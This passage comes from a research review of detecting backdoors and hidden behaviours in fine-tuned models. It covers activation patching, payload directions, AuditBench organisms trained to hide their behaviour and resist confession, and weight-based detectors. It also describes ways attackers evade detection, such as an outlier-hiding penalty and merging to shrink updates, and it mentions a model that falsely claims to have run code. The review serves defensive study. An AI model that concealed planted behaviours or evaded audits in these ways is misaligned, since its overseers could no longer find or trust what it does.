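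These small differences are in the size of the update, not its concentration. Lelle also compared the singular values of the 1.5B adapters. Spectral entropy in the MLP was somewhat lower in the poisoned adapters, with an AUROC of 0.92, which fits a slightly more concentrated update. But several more direct measures of concentration had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, close to guessing. Lelle therefore rejects the idea that the backdoor shows up as one dominant singular direction, and builds a weight-based detector on the norms instead.

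The extra growth may not come from the trigger itself. A poisoned training set contains the same injection prompts with opposite labels, and the model can fit both only by attending to a few words at the start. This is harder than the clean task, and a harder task may require larger weight changes whether or not it is malicious. A better control would train adapters on an equally difficult but harmless exception, such as answering in French after a certain phrase. Clean adapters trained on the same copied prompts, with the RFC phrase in front but the correct label, would not settle the question because they would have nothing difficult to learn.

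### Activation patching

Growth in the weights doesn't establish which matrices produce the backdoored response. For that, Lelle used activation patching, which replaces part of one model's internal activity with activity from another model and checks whether the behaviour survives. The procedure had four steps:

1. Give the clean adapter 30 injection prompts with the trigger, and store the output of one kind of matrix, such as down_proj, in four consecutive layers.
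2. Run the poisoned adapter on the same prompts, but replace the output of those matrices with the stored values.
3. Count how many prompts the poisoned adapter still lets through.
4. Move the four-layer window along by one layer and repeat, for 25 windows in all.

Without patching, the trigger worked on 22 of the 30 prompts, a rate of 0.733.

| Patched matrix | Lowest attack success | Layers of that window | Windows below 0.30 |
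|---|---|---|---|
| down_proj | 0.033 | 18–21 | 13 of 25 |
| gate_proj | 0.100 | 17–20 | 6 of 25 |
| v_proj | 0.467 | 20–23 | 0 of 25 |

Patching down_proj in the right four layers left the trigger working on one prompt out of 30, while patching gate_proj, the matrix that grew most, left it working on three. Lelle had at first taken the growth of gate_proj as a sign that the backdoor ran through it, but withdrew that explanation after this experiment. The response appears to depend on the MLPs in the middle and later layers, roughly 14 to 25.

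Part of the gap between the two matrices follows from the order of computation. Since down_proj is the last step of the MLP, replacing its output also discards everything that gate_proj and up_proj computed in that layer. Patching down_proj therefore tests the whole MLP, and the experiment can't establish that the changes to down_proj's weights matter more than those to gate_proj's. Resetting the update to one matrix at a time could separate their effects.

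Patching v_proj cut the number of successful prompts from 22 to 14 in the most affected window, and Lelle did not patch the other attention matrices, so Lelle's conclusion that attention's value pathway plays no causal role is too strong. The study also compares only one clean and one poisoned adapter, and its four-layer windows can blur the location of an effect by up to three layers.

Attention clearly takes part in other backdoored models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports patching experiments on models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, using French and German triggers. These patches went in the opposite direction, copying the activity of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism, from prompts with a real trigger into prompts with a fake one. A few heads in the upper layers accounted for most of the effect at all three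 sizes. Attention heads may pass on the information that a trigger is present, which the MLPs then turn into a response, but neither experiment tested this sequence.

### Reading the payload from the leading direction

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues searched the weights for the attacker's response, the word "HACKED". In the Llama-3.2-3B adapters, they computed the strongest singular direction of the update to layer 21's o_proj matrix, which writes the result of attention back into the model's representation. They then projected that direction onto the vocabulary to score how strongly it promotes each token.

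For each adapter, they listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens and recorded the position of the first one related to "HACK". They counted an adapter with no such token as 21. The average positions were:

| Adapters | Average position of the payload |
|---|---|
| Clean | 21.0 |
| 1% poisoned examples | 20.35 |
| 3% poisoned examples | 9.59 |
| 5% poisoned examples | 4.75 |

The leading direction aligns more closely with the payload when the mapping appears more often in the training data, as the argument from repetition predicts. When 1% of the training data is poisoned, the payload is usually unreadable.

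This seems to conflict with Lelle's finding that the backdoor was not a dominant direction, but the adapters differ in two relevant ways. Lelle's backdoor could spread over 196 matrices, while the backdoor in the adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues was confined to four matrices in one layer. Lelle's payload, BENIGN, is also a normal answer in the clean task, so a direction that promotes it would not be unusual in a clean adapter.

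The clean value of 21.0 is a weak baseline for the same reason. Clean adapters were not trained to write "HACKED", so there is no reason to expect the word in their leading direction. A more informative comparison would check whether a clean adapter's leading direction promotes that adapter's own most frequent answers. If it does, the probe detects a repeated response, malicious or not. An inspector who doesn't know the payload would then have to judge from the list of tokens whether the response is suspicious.

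### A changed direction with the same singular values

A backdoor can also change the direction of a weight update without making the update more concentrated. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In their main experiments, they trained only the module that translates image features into input for the language model. They did not use LoRA, so the training method did not restrict the update to a low rank. The triggers were patterns added to the image, and the payload was the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

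Yang and colleagues compared each backdoored update with the update from clean training on the same task. For all six attacks, the two updates had nearly identical singular values. They then measured the angles between the five strongest input directions of one update and those of the other. An angle of 0° means that both updates use a direction, and 90° means that only one does. Most angles were below 30°, but one exceeded 70° in every comparison.

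Removing the unshared direction from the backdoored update cut attack success to zero. Keeping only that direction produced a weak attack, so the backdoor also relies on directions that serve the ordinary task. The removal method worked both on LoRA adapters and on a model in which all 7 billion parameters had been trained. It failed against several attacks when Yang and colleagues compared only the three strongest directions, which suggests that the backdoor was not always among them.

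Learned cues also appeared outside the strongest directions in other experiments. In Zhong and Raghunathan's poisoned model, the backdoor lay along the twelfth strongest direction of one matrix. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) examines shortcuts, which are accidental cues in the training data that a model comes to rely on and are in some ways like unintended triggers. It reports that updates from full fine-tuning were not approximately low-rank and that the shortcuts depended on the weaker singular directions. Deleting those directions reduced the models' reliance on the shortcuts.

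None of the measures based on singular values alone would catch the backdoors that Yang and colleagues describe. Finding them requires a clean update for the same task to compare against, though a rough one from a few training steps on 64 clean examples was enough. Even then, a direction that the two updates don't share shows only that the model learned something the clean reference did not, which might well be a harmless extra skill.

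### Why backdoors survive later LoRA training

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, for the claim that a backdoor dominates the update. But Luong and Chen studied a different situation. They planted backdoors in whole models by full fine-tuning, then tested whether further training on clean data would remove them. The LoRA updates they measured were clean and were added to the poisoned weights.

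Before the clean training, the trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The next table gives attack success afterwards for backdoors triggered by the rare token "mn". The clean task was judging either the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) or whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA).

| Model | SST-2, full fine-tuning | SST-2, LoRA | CoLA, full fine-tuning | CoLA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
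| RoBERTa | 13.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LoRA left the backdoor almost intact every time. Full fine-tuning's advantage over LoRA depends on the task. It weakened the backdoor on film reviews, by widely varying amounts, but had no effect on it in the grammar task.

The usual explanation is that LoRA's rank is too low. Luong and Chen argue that the real problems are the strength and direction of the update. For a simple linear classifier, they derive a condition under which an update ΔW, scaled by s, overrides the backdoor:

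s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ > ρ_bd σ_pre

The right-hand side measures how strongly the poisoned weights push towards the attacker's label. It combines σ_pre, the largest singular value of those weights, with ρ_bd, a number between 0 and 1 for how fully the trigger exploits it. The left-hand side measures how strongly the new update pushes towards the correct label. σ_Δ is the update's largest singular value, ρ_cl measures how well the update supports the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr measures how much of that support the trigger can take away. If σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.25, the update needs a scale of more than 40. The guarantee holds only if ρ_bd is the backdoor's actual strength, but Luong and Chen's formal assumption makes it a minimum, so a stronger backdoor could survive at the same scale.

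In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the LoRA updates was far smaller than that of the pretrained weights in every plotted layer. The poisoned models were already good at the clean task, so the adapter had little left to learn and its support for the correct labels stayed weak. When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished LoRA update in LLaMA, attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then fell sharply, as the condition predicts. At a scale of 128, accuracy on clean inputs also fell.

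RoRA, a modified training method, strengthens the update and steers it away from the main directions of the pretrained weights. It reduced attack success for BERT on film reviews from 99.7% to 7.5%. It was much less effective on the grammar task with a whole sentence as the trigger, where attack success remained at 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa.

A model can have a working backdoor even when its adapter is clean. If the base model was already poisoned, the adapter's ΔW contains only the changes from later, harmless training, so an inspector cannot find the trigger by measuring that update, however sensitive the measurement.

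## Narrow training data as a source of the trace

Poisoned examples usually share a topic, a format or a response, so a trace of narrow training is easy to mistake for a trace of a backdoor.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that narrow training alone can leave a trace. The researchers measured activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, rather than weights. Changes in the weights produce the changes in activations, but the activation difference at any one layer also includes changes passed on from earlier layers, so it can't be used to work out the singular values of a particular weight update.

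### Reading the activation difference

The method requires the fine-tuned model and the model it started from, but not the training data:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 texts from a general pretraining corpus, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens.
3. Average these differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.

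The result for position j is

δⱼ = average of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)]

where h is the activation. Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular text and leaves a constant shift, which the fine-tuned model adds whatever it is reading.

Minder and colleagues translated this shift into tokens with two methods. The logit lens treats the shift as the model's final representation and scores every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the shift into the model while it processes a prompt of repeated tokens, then records which token the model predicts next. For a model trained on false cake-baking tips, Patchscope's top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". Another model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, and its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

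They also steered the models by adding a multiple of the shift to the activations while they answered an ordinary request, using the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model brought in cats, and a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

Finally, they gave the token lists and the steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts to an investigating agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to describe what the fine-tuning was for, and in some runs it could first ask both models a few questions. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad topic, such as cake baking, while a 4 or 5 required details such as the specific false tips.

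### Results on 33 model organisms

Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, machine-written articles that treat the false claim as true. Six had learned to play a guessing game about a secret word, and one was the cat model. The other six showed emergent misalignment: training on one kind of bad advice had made them misbehave more widely.

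| Agent | Questions allowed | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the activation differences did better without asking any questions than the chat-only agent did with 50. Chat alone was enough, though, for many of the guessing-game models, whose replies openly discuss the game.

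None of these organisms has a backdoor, so a readable trace doesn't require a trigger. It doesn't require LoRA either. When the researchers retrained three small models on three of the false facts with full fine-tuning, the trace was slightly stronger than with LoRA. By contrast, full fine-tuning almost never produces intruder dimensions.

Harmless training can also leave the trace. Three models adapted to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images showed a much weaker version of it. Using only the activation differences, the agent still described their training better than an agent that could only ask the models 50 questions. The training examples for these models were less alike than those for the organisms, which may be why the trace was weaker. Ordinary chat training, which is broader still, left almost no trace in the three models tested.

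The trace of a narrow run can be detectable within a much larger change. In one test, the researchers compared the organisms with the base models from before chat training, so the difference included both chat training and the false facts. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before.

### The overfitting explanation

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict all of them slightly better by always giving cake-related words a higher probability, even where the text gives no reason to.

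They tested this with an ablation, which removes one component of a model's activity to find out what it does. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along δ with the original model's:

h′ = P·h(original) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned), with P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. If the shift is overfitting, this replacement should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting unrelated text.

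The first prediction held in all three models tested. The second held for the Qwen and Llama models but not for Gemma 3 1B, which became slightly worse on unrelated text. Replacing components along arbitrary directions did about as much damage to Gemma, probably because fine-tuning had moved its activations so far that any replacement disrupted the model.

The second prediction is more informative, because removing anything useful that a model learned from its fine-tuning data would make it worse on that data, whether or not it had overfitted. The evidence for overfitting therefore comes mainly from two small models trained on false facts. Overfitting is plausible in the other kinds of organism, but this experiment didn't include them.

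A constant shift could come from one strong direction in the weight update. If the input direction v lines up with a component that all activations share, the term σuvᵀa is nearly the same for every token. Harmless narrow data could then concentrate an update just as the argument from repetition predicts for a backdoor. However, many weak directions across several layers could add up to the same shift. Settling this would require comparing the singular values of updates from equally narrow clean and poisoned data sets.

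### Mixing in unrelated data

If narrowness causes the trace, broader data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding just 4,000 web texts weakened the trace substantially, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the baseline level. With equal numbers of documents and web texts, no agent achieved an average grade above 2.

The added data also weakened the implanted beliefs. The researchers measured belief in a false fact by averaging three tests: a two-option question, an open-ended question, and a choice between descriptions of a true and a false world. Llama's score dropped noticeably, and the other two models' scores dropped less. Using fewer synthetic documents also weakened the beliefs. A fainter trace may therefore be partly due to a weaker implanted belief.

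The misaligned models are a better test because adding ordinary conversations to the bad advice weakened the trace but reduced the misalignment only slightly. At least part of the trace is therefore unnecessary for the behaviour. Some of the trace remained, though, and the agent still did better than the chat-only agent with 50 questions.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, using seven training methods and three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tried to hold the strength of the behaviour constant by tuning the learning rate and the amount of data so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

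They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to identify the quirk. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two. It made little difference in the other four. Mixing in unrelated data may therefore have worked so well for Minder and colleagues partly because it weakened the implanted beliefs, although the two groups also used different tools.

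Two other changes hid the quirks more consistently. One was rebuilding a stage of the model's original preference training with some examples altered to favour the quirk, which usually produced one of the least readable organisms. The other was distillation, in which a clean model from another family learns the quirk by imitating an organism's answers. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in directly trained organisms. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual organisms are readable partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style, which the imitators are never trained on.

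### Narrow training without a readable trace

Narrow training doesn't always leave this trace. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions, for example by choosing a lower dose when the patient is Asian. This resembles a backdoor, with the patient's description as the trigger. They scored the activation differences on a scale where 1 means the model is indistinguishable from the original. Every version trained without added chat data scored at least 0.989. Models trained on synthetic documents about cake baking scored only 0.75 to 0.78.

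The difference may come from what the model had to predict. Training on a synthetic document rewards the model for predicting all of the text, so a constant tendency towards the topic of cakes helps throughout. The clinical training rewarded only the choice of answer, and a constant tendency towards medicine is of little use in making that choice. A detector based on this trace could flag a harmless model trained on recipes and miss the biased clinical model.

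Since there was almost no trace to remove, Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default. It made the models' written reasoning easier to tell from the original's in all six of their comparisons. They recommend merging the organism with the original model instead:

W(merged) = (1 − q)W₀ + qW(organism)

Here q is between 0 and 1. Subtracting W₀ from both sides gives an update of qΔW, so merging multiplies every singular value by q and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. The update's Frobenius norm shrinks, while its leading share, spectral entropy and stable rank stay the same.

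In a model with an age bias, merging at q = 0.8 barely changed the rate of biased answers, but at 0.6 or below the rate fell under the researchers' threshold for a successful implant. If a backdoor survives merging equally well, an attacker could shrink its update by a fifth with little loss of effectiveness. In Lelle's experiments, poisoning enlarged the updates by about 4% at most, so a detector that relies on their absolute size would probably miss the merged version.

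### Training methods in AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, varied the training method on purpose so that their results would not depend on a single recipe. Their main collection has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They built each behaviour in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two kinds of training against confession:

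1. Train a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the behaviour. The data is either 6,000 conversations, half of them demonstrations and half ordinary chat, or 40,000 synthetic documents about evaluations in which the model showed the behaviour.
2. Use automated attacks to extract confessions from a model told to play the part, and have another model rewrite the answers so that they reveal nothing.
3. Freeze the first adapter and train a second one on the rewritten answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only imitates these answers, while Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also penalizes the original confessions.
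4. Add the two adapters together.

The combined update can have a higher rank than either adapter, up to the sum of their ranks. It also contains both changes that implant the behaviour and changes that make the model less likely to admit it. A detector applied to the combined update could respond to either kind of change.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, usually with one additional tool, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Averaged over the tools, at least one guess was right in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and SFT, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained with conversations and KTO.

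Tools that use activations helped mainly with the easiest group, the models trained with documents and SFT, where they raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. On the KTO-trained models, the same tools lowered average success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

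The document-trained models may be easier to audit partly because of the format of their data. The most successful tool had models continue the beginnings of many plain texts, which is close to how the document-trained models had learned the behaviour. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models trained with documents and SFT. Document-trained models also confessed more readily. Half of the conversation data was ordinary chat, and this dilution may have made the models trained on it harder to audit. The comparison therefore shows that the training recipe matters, but it does not isolate narrowness as the cause.

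Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tunes may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. Every model in the collection also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates measure how often the agent could identify that behaviour, not how often it would wrongly report one in a clean model.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested for hidden behaviour by training the model further. They took examples of a suspected behaviour, trained only a random fraction p of the available parameters on them, and measured how strongly the behaviour appeared in new answers. They then divided this by the result of training all the parameters:

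R = score with fraction p trained / score with everything trained

They hypothesise that a model which already has the behaviour will reach a higher R than a comparable model without it. The choice of p matters because neither model learns anything with too few parameters, and both learn the behaviour with all of them.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) indicated that nobody was reviewing the answers. Under that prompt, one version, for instance, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from clean controls. But when the researchers trained 5% of the parameters on examples without the special system prompt, each model showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control.

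They also tested AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Seven of 13 candidates passed a preliminary check that they showed their intended behaviour, and the method separated all seven from the original Qwen3-14B. The separation was clearest when 10–20% of a new LoRA adapter's parameters were trainable. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples were recommendations to dismiss internal safety checks and release powerful models quickly.

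These results suggest that a hidden behaviour is stored in a form that a small further change can extend to ordinary prompts. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured how few free parameters a model needs to learn a task, and by similar reasoning, a model that already has the behaviour needs fewer.

The results do not show where the behaviour is stored. Kane and colleagues chose the trainable parameters at random, and changes to one part of the model can make use of a response stored in another. R could therefore be high whether the behaviour is held in a few weights or spread over the whole model.

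The method also picked out behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trainable, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, and an extensive search of prompts had found neither in the model. The signal is therefore not confined to narrow fine-tunes. But ordinary safety training discourages outbursts and drug recommendations, which may make them harder to learn whether or not the model has a hidden tendency towards them.

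Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, so an auditor must already have some idea of what to look for.

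## Detectors that inspect the final layer or the whole model

Some of the earliest weight-based detectors needed neither examples of the hidden behaviour nor a base model for comparison. Researchers built them for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A backdoor typically makes the classifier assign any picture with the trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to a single class chosen by the attacker.

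### The target class's row

In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) looked for the backdoor in the classifier's last weight matrix. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers z, called its features. The last matrix has one row for each class, and multiplying a row by z gives that class's score.

In training, each picture changes row i by

change in Wᵢ = η(yᵢ − pᵢ)z

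where η is the learning rate, pᵢ is the model's probability for class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The error yᵢ − pᵢ is therefore positive only for the labelled class. Each row gains positive multiples of the features of its own class and loses multiples of the features of every other class.

Poisoned pictures break this pattern. A stop sign and a speed limit sign that both carry the trigger are labeled as the target class, so the target row gains positive multiples of features from every class. In most image networks, these features come from a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the gains can only raise the row's weights. Fields and colleagues therefore expected the target row to have an unusually high average weight.

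### Dixon's Q-test

Row averages also differ in a clean model, so the detector has to judge whether the highest one stands out enough. Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q-test, a test from 1950 for a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the two highest values by the whole range:

Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

Row sums give the same Q as row averages because all rows have the same number of weights. The threshold for Q comes from statistical tables. With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence.

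The row sums in this example are invented:

| Invented eight-class model | Row sums in ascending order | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.5, −1.2, −1.0, −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 / 1.6 = 0.19 |
| One backdoor | −1.5, −1.2, −1.0, −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 2.1 | 2.3 / 3.6 = 0.64 |
| Two backdoors with different targets | −1.5, −1.2, −1.0, −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, 1.9, 2.1 | 0.2 / 3.6 = 0.06 |

The test flags only the model with one backdoor, and the class with the sum of 2.1 is the suspected target. It misses the model with two backdoors because its two highest row sums are close together. The test is also useless for a classifier with two classes, because the second-highest value is also the lowest and Q is always 1.

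### Results on image models

Fields and colleagues tested more than 700 models. Most of them, 174 backdoored and 502 clean, came from TrojAI, a research programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). The triggers were either small polygons or Instagram filters, which alter the whole picture. The error rates depend on the threshold for Q:

| Trigger | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
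|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Polygon | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 44.6% | 4.7% |

The paper's main claim, that the test detects 98% of backdoored models with under 4% false alarms, holds only for polygon triggers. For filter triggers, the paper reports a 2% miss rate at 9% false alarms in the text but a 16.3% miss rate in its table of error rates. Fields and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same labelled models they tested on, so the test could make more errors on a new collection.

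The test made no errors on 60 traffic-sign classifiers, 40 of them backdoored. The target row also stood out in face and speech recognition models that other researchers had poisoned by retraining only part of a finished network. It did not stand out in a model that estimates age, because the attack had raised the row's average only slightly from an unusually low starting value.

An attacker who knows about the test can evade it. Fields and colleagues trained backdoored models with an added penalty on the gap between the target row's average and the overall average, and the outlier disappeared. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the trigger's success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty left a new trace by shifting many weights in the target row to nearly the same small negative value. A detector would need a separate check to catch this, and the attacker could train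 against that check too.

### Language models of code

*On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) looked for the same signature in models that read code. The study used nine pretrained models, including CodeBERT and several versions of CodeT5, and two binary classification tasks. In defect detection, the model judges whether a piece of code is vulnerable, and in clone detection, it judges whether two pieces of code are clones. The trigger was either a renamed variable or dead code, a statement that has no effect on the program. It made the model label vulnerable code as safe, or unrelated pieces of code as clones.

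The researchers examined 27 poisoned versions of these models. The trigger worked at least 97% of the time in clone detection. In defect detection, it worked 93–99% of the time with renamed variables and 43–87% with dead code. Because Q is always 1 when there are two classes, they instead plotted the distribution of the weights in each of the final layer's two rows. The signature would shift the target row's curve to the right of the other, but none of the plots showed this.

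They then froze the pretrained weights of four models and trained only the classifier on poisoned defect-detection data. This left the final layer as the only place the model could store the backdoor, but there was still no visible shift. The frozen models learned little, however, which weakens this test. Their accuracy on clean code was only 55–57%, and the trigger worked 61–74% of the time with renamed variables and at most 25% with dead code. Judging plots by eye could also miss a small difference.

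Hussain and colleagues suggest that the signature is missing because the code models are larger, which lets the backdoor spread over more weights, and because the triggers are subtler, so learning them takes smaller changes. The frozen models are evidence against the first reason, because in them the backdoor could not spread beyond the classifier.

A more likely reason is that some of the features were negative. The code models are transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and their final features usually include both positive and negative numbers. Adding the features (3, −3) to a row changes how the row responds to an input but leaves its sum unchanged. The target row can therefore learn the trigger without raising its average. Hussain and colleagues did not test this explanation.

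Results on image models partly support it. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) retested the row-average detector on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean image models. Even with thresholds tuned separately for each data set and architecture, the detector caught only 57.8% of the backdoored models and flagged 15.5% of the clean ones. It caught every backdoored GoogleNet, an architecture with non-negative features, on both data sets that included one, and it failed on a vision transformer. But non-negative features are not enough to produce the signature. VGG16 also has them, yet in a separate test with patch triggers the detector caught only 3% of the backdoored VGG16 models on one data set and 45% on another.

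Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain why. Suppose the trigger adds δ to the features z of a clean picture. The target class t then leads another class j by

(wₜ − wⱼ)·z + (wₜ − wⱼ)·δ + (bₜ − bⱼ)

where w is a class's row and b is its bias, a constant added to its score. Training can increase this lead by raising the whole target row, by adjusting just the weights that line up with δ, or by raising the target's bias. The row average is a reliable sign only if the whole row rises. In one backdoored ResNet-18, the average was unremarkable but the target class had the largest bias.

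Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several statistics of the final layer's weights and biases. It caught 97.2% of more than 5,000 backdoored image models and flagged 0.95% of clean ones. Yu, Yin and colleagues' detector, HTell, feeds random numbers directly into the final layers and checks whether the outputs favour one class. It caught 99.0% of backdoored image models, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. HTell isn't strictly weight-based because it runs part of the model, and calibrating it took 570 labelled models. Neither benchmark included language models, so these results don't show that a better choice of statistics would have made the method work for code.

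Other parts of a code model may be no more revealing. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes another study by Hussain and colleagues, in which the attention weights and biases of clean and poisoned CodeBERT models did not differ significantly.

### Linear classification of the whole model

A pattern too faint to notice in any one group of weights may still be detectable across many. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, made no assumption about where a backdoor changes the model. In the competitions of the title, the organisers release a set of models labelled clean or backdoored, and contestants use them to build a detector for unlabelled ones. Huster and colleagues treated every weight as a possible clue. Their basic method, for models that share an architecture, is:

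1. If all the models started from the same pretrained model, subtract its weights.
2. Divide each block of weights, such as one matrix, by its standard deviation.
3. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate the labelled clean and backdoored models in cross-validation.
4. From these, keep the 1,000 individual weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each remaining weight a coefficient.

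For a new model with values x, the result is

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·x + b))

where c is the list of coefficients and b a constant. A weight raises the probability if its value differs from the average in the direction typical of the backdoored models.

Subtracting the pretrained weights leaves the weight update ΔW. On its own, this step shifts every model by the same amount, so it can't make clean and backdoored models easier to separate. Dividing the result by the standard deviation then removes the overall size of each block's update and leaves its pattern. On the TrojAI question-answering models, the AUROC was 0.97 with subtraction and 0.90 without it.

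Weight size alone was a poor sign of a backdoor. Huster and colleagues had expected backdoored models to have larger Frobenius norms because they must react strongly to a small trigger. But in one set of image classifiers, the average norms of backdoored and clean models overlapped so much that using them to detect backdoors was no better than guessing. A detector that used the norm of each block separately reached 64% accuracy.

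Weights are also hard to compare between models trained from random starting weights, because swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what a network computes. The weight at a given position in one model therefore has no particular relation to the weight at that position in another. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting each block's weights from smallest to largest, so that the classifier compares, for example, the 500th smallest weight in each model. Sorting discards each weight's location within its block, so any remaining signal lies in the distribution of values.

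| Models | Starting point | AUROC, unsorted | AUROC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 images | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer for traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Language models for question answering | Pretrained | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Sorting made detection possible for models with random starting weights. For the question-answering models, where positions already matched, it destroyed useful information.

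The method generally needs about 50 labelled models of each architecture. In one round of the TrojAI competition on language tasks, only about 23 were available for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Adding labelled models from the test set raised the average AUROC to 0.77.

In a small experiment on images of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the sorted classifier on models with one trigger and tested it on models with another. Its AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00, so it had learned more than the traces of a single trigger. However, all the models came from the same controlled set-up, which a real inspector can't count on.

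### Results from the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme began in 2020 and tested many detectors on models withheld from the competing teams. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes a second approach to whole-model classification, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). The ICSI detector summarises each layer or channel with statistics such as the mean, the norms, the stable rank and the spectral entropy. A classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from labelled models which combinations of these statistics accompany a backdoor.

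The next table compares AUROCs on hidden test models. The last column gives the best result from any other competitor as of Huster and colleagues' paper.

| Round and task | Linear classifier | ICSI statistics | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
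| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Both methods did much worse in round 13 than in the others. In that round, the test models differed from the training models in their triggers and other characteristics. The only detector that scored above 0.8 used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor.

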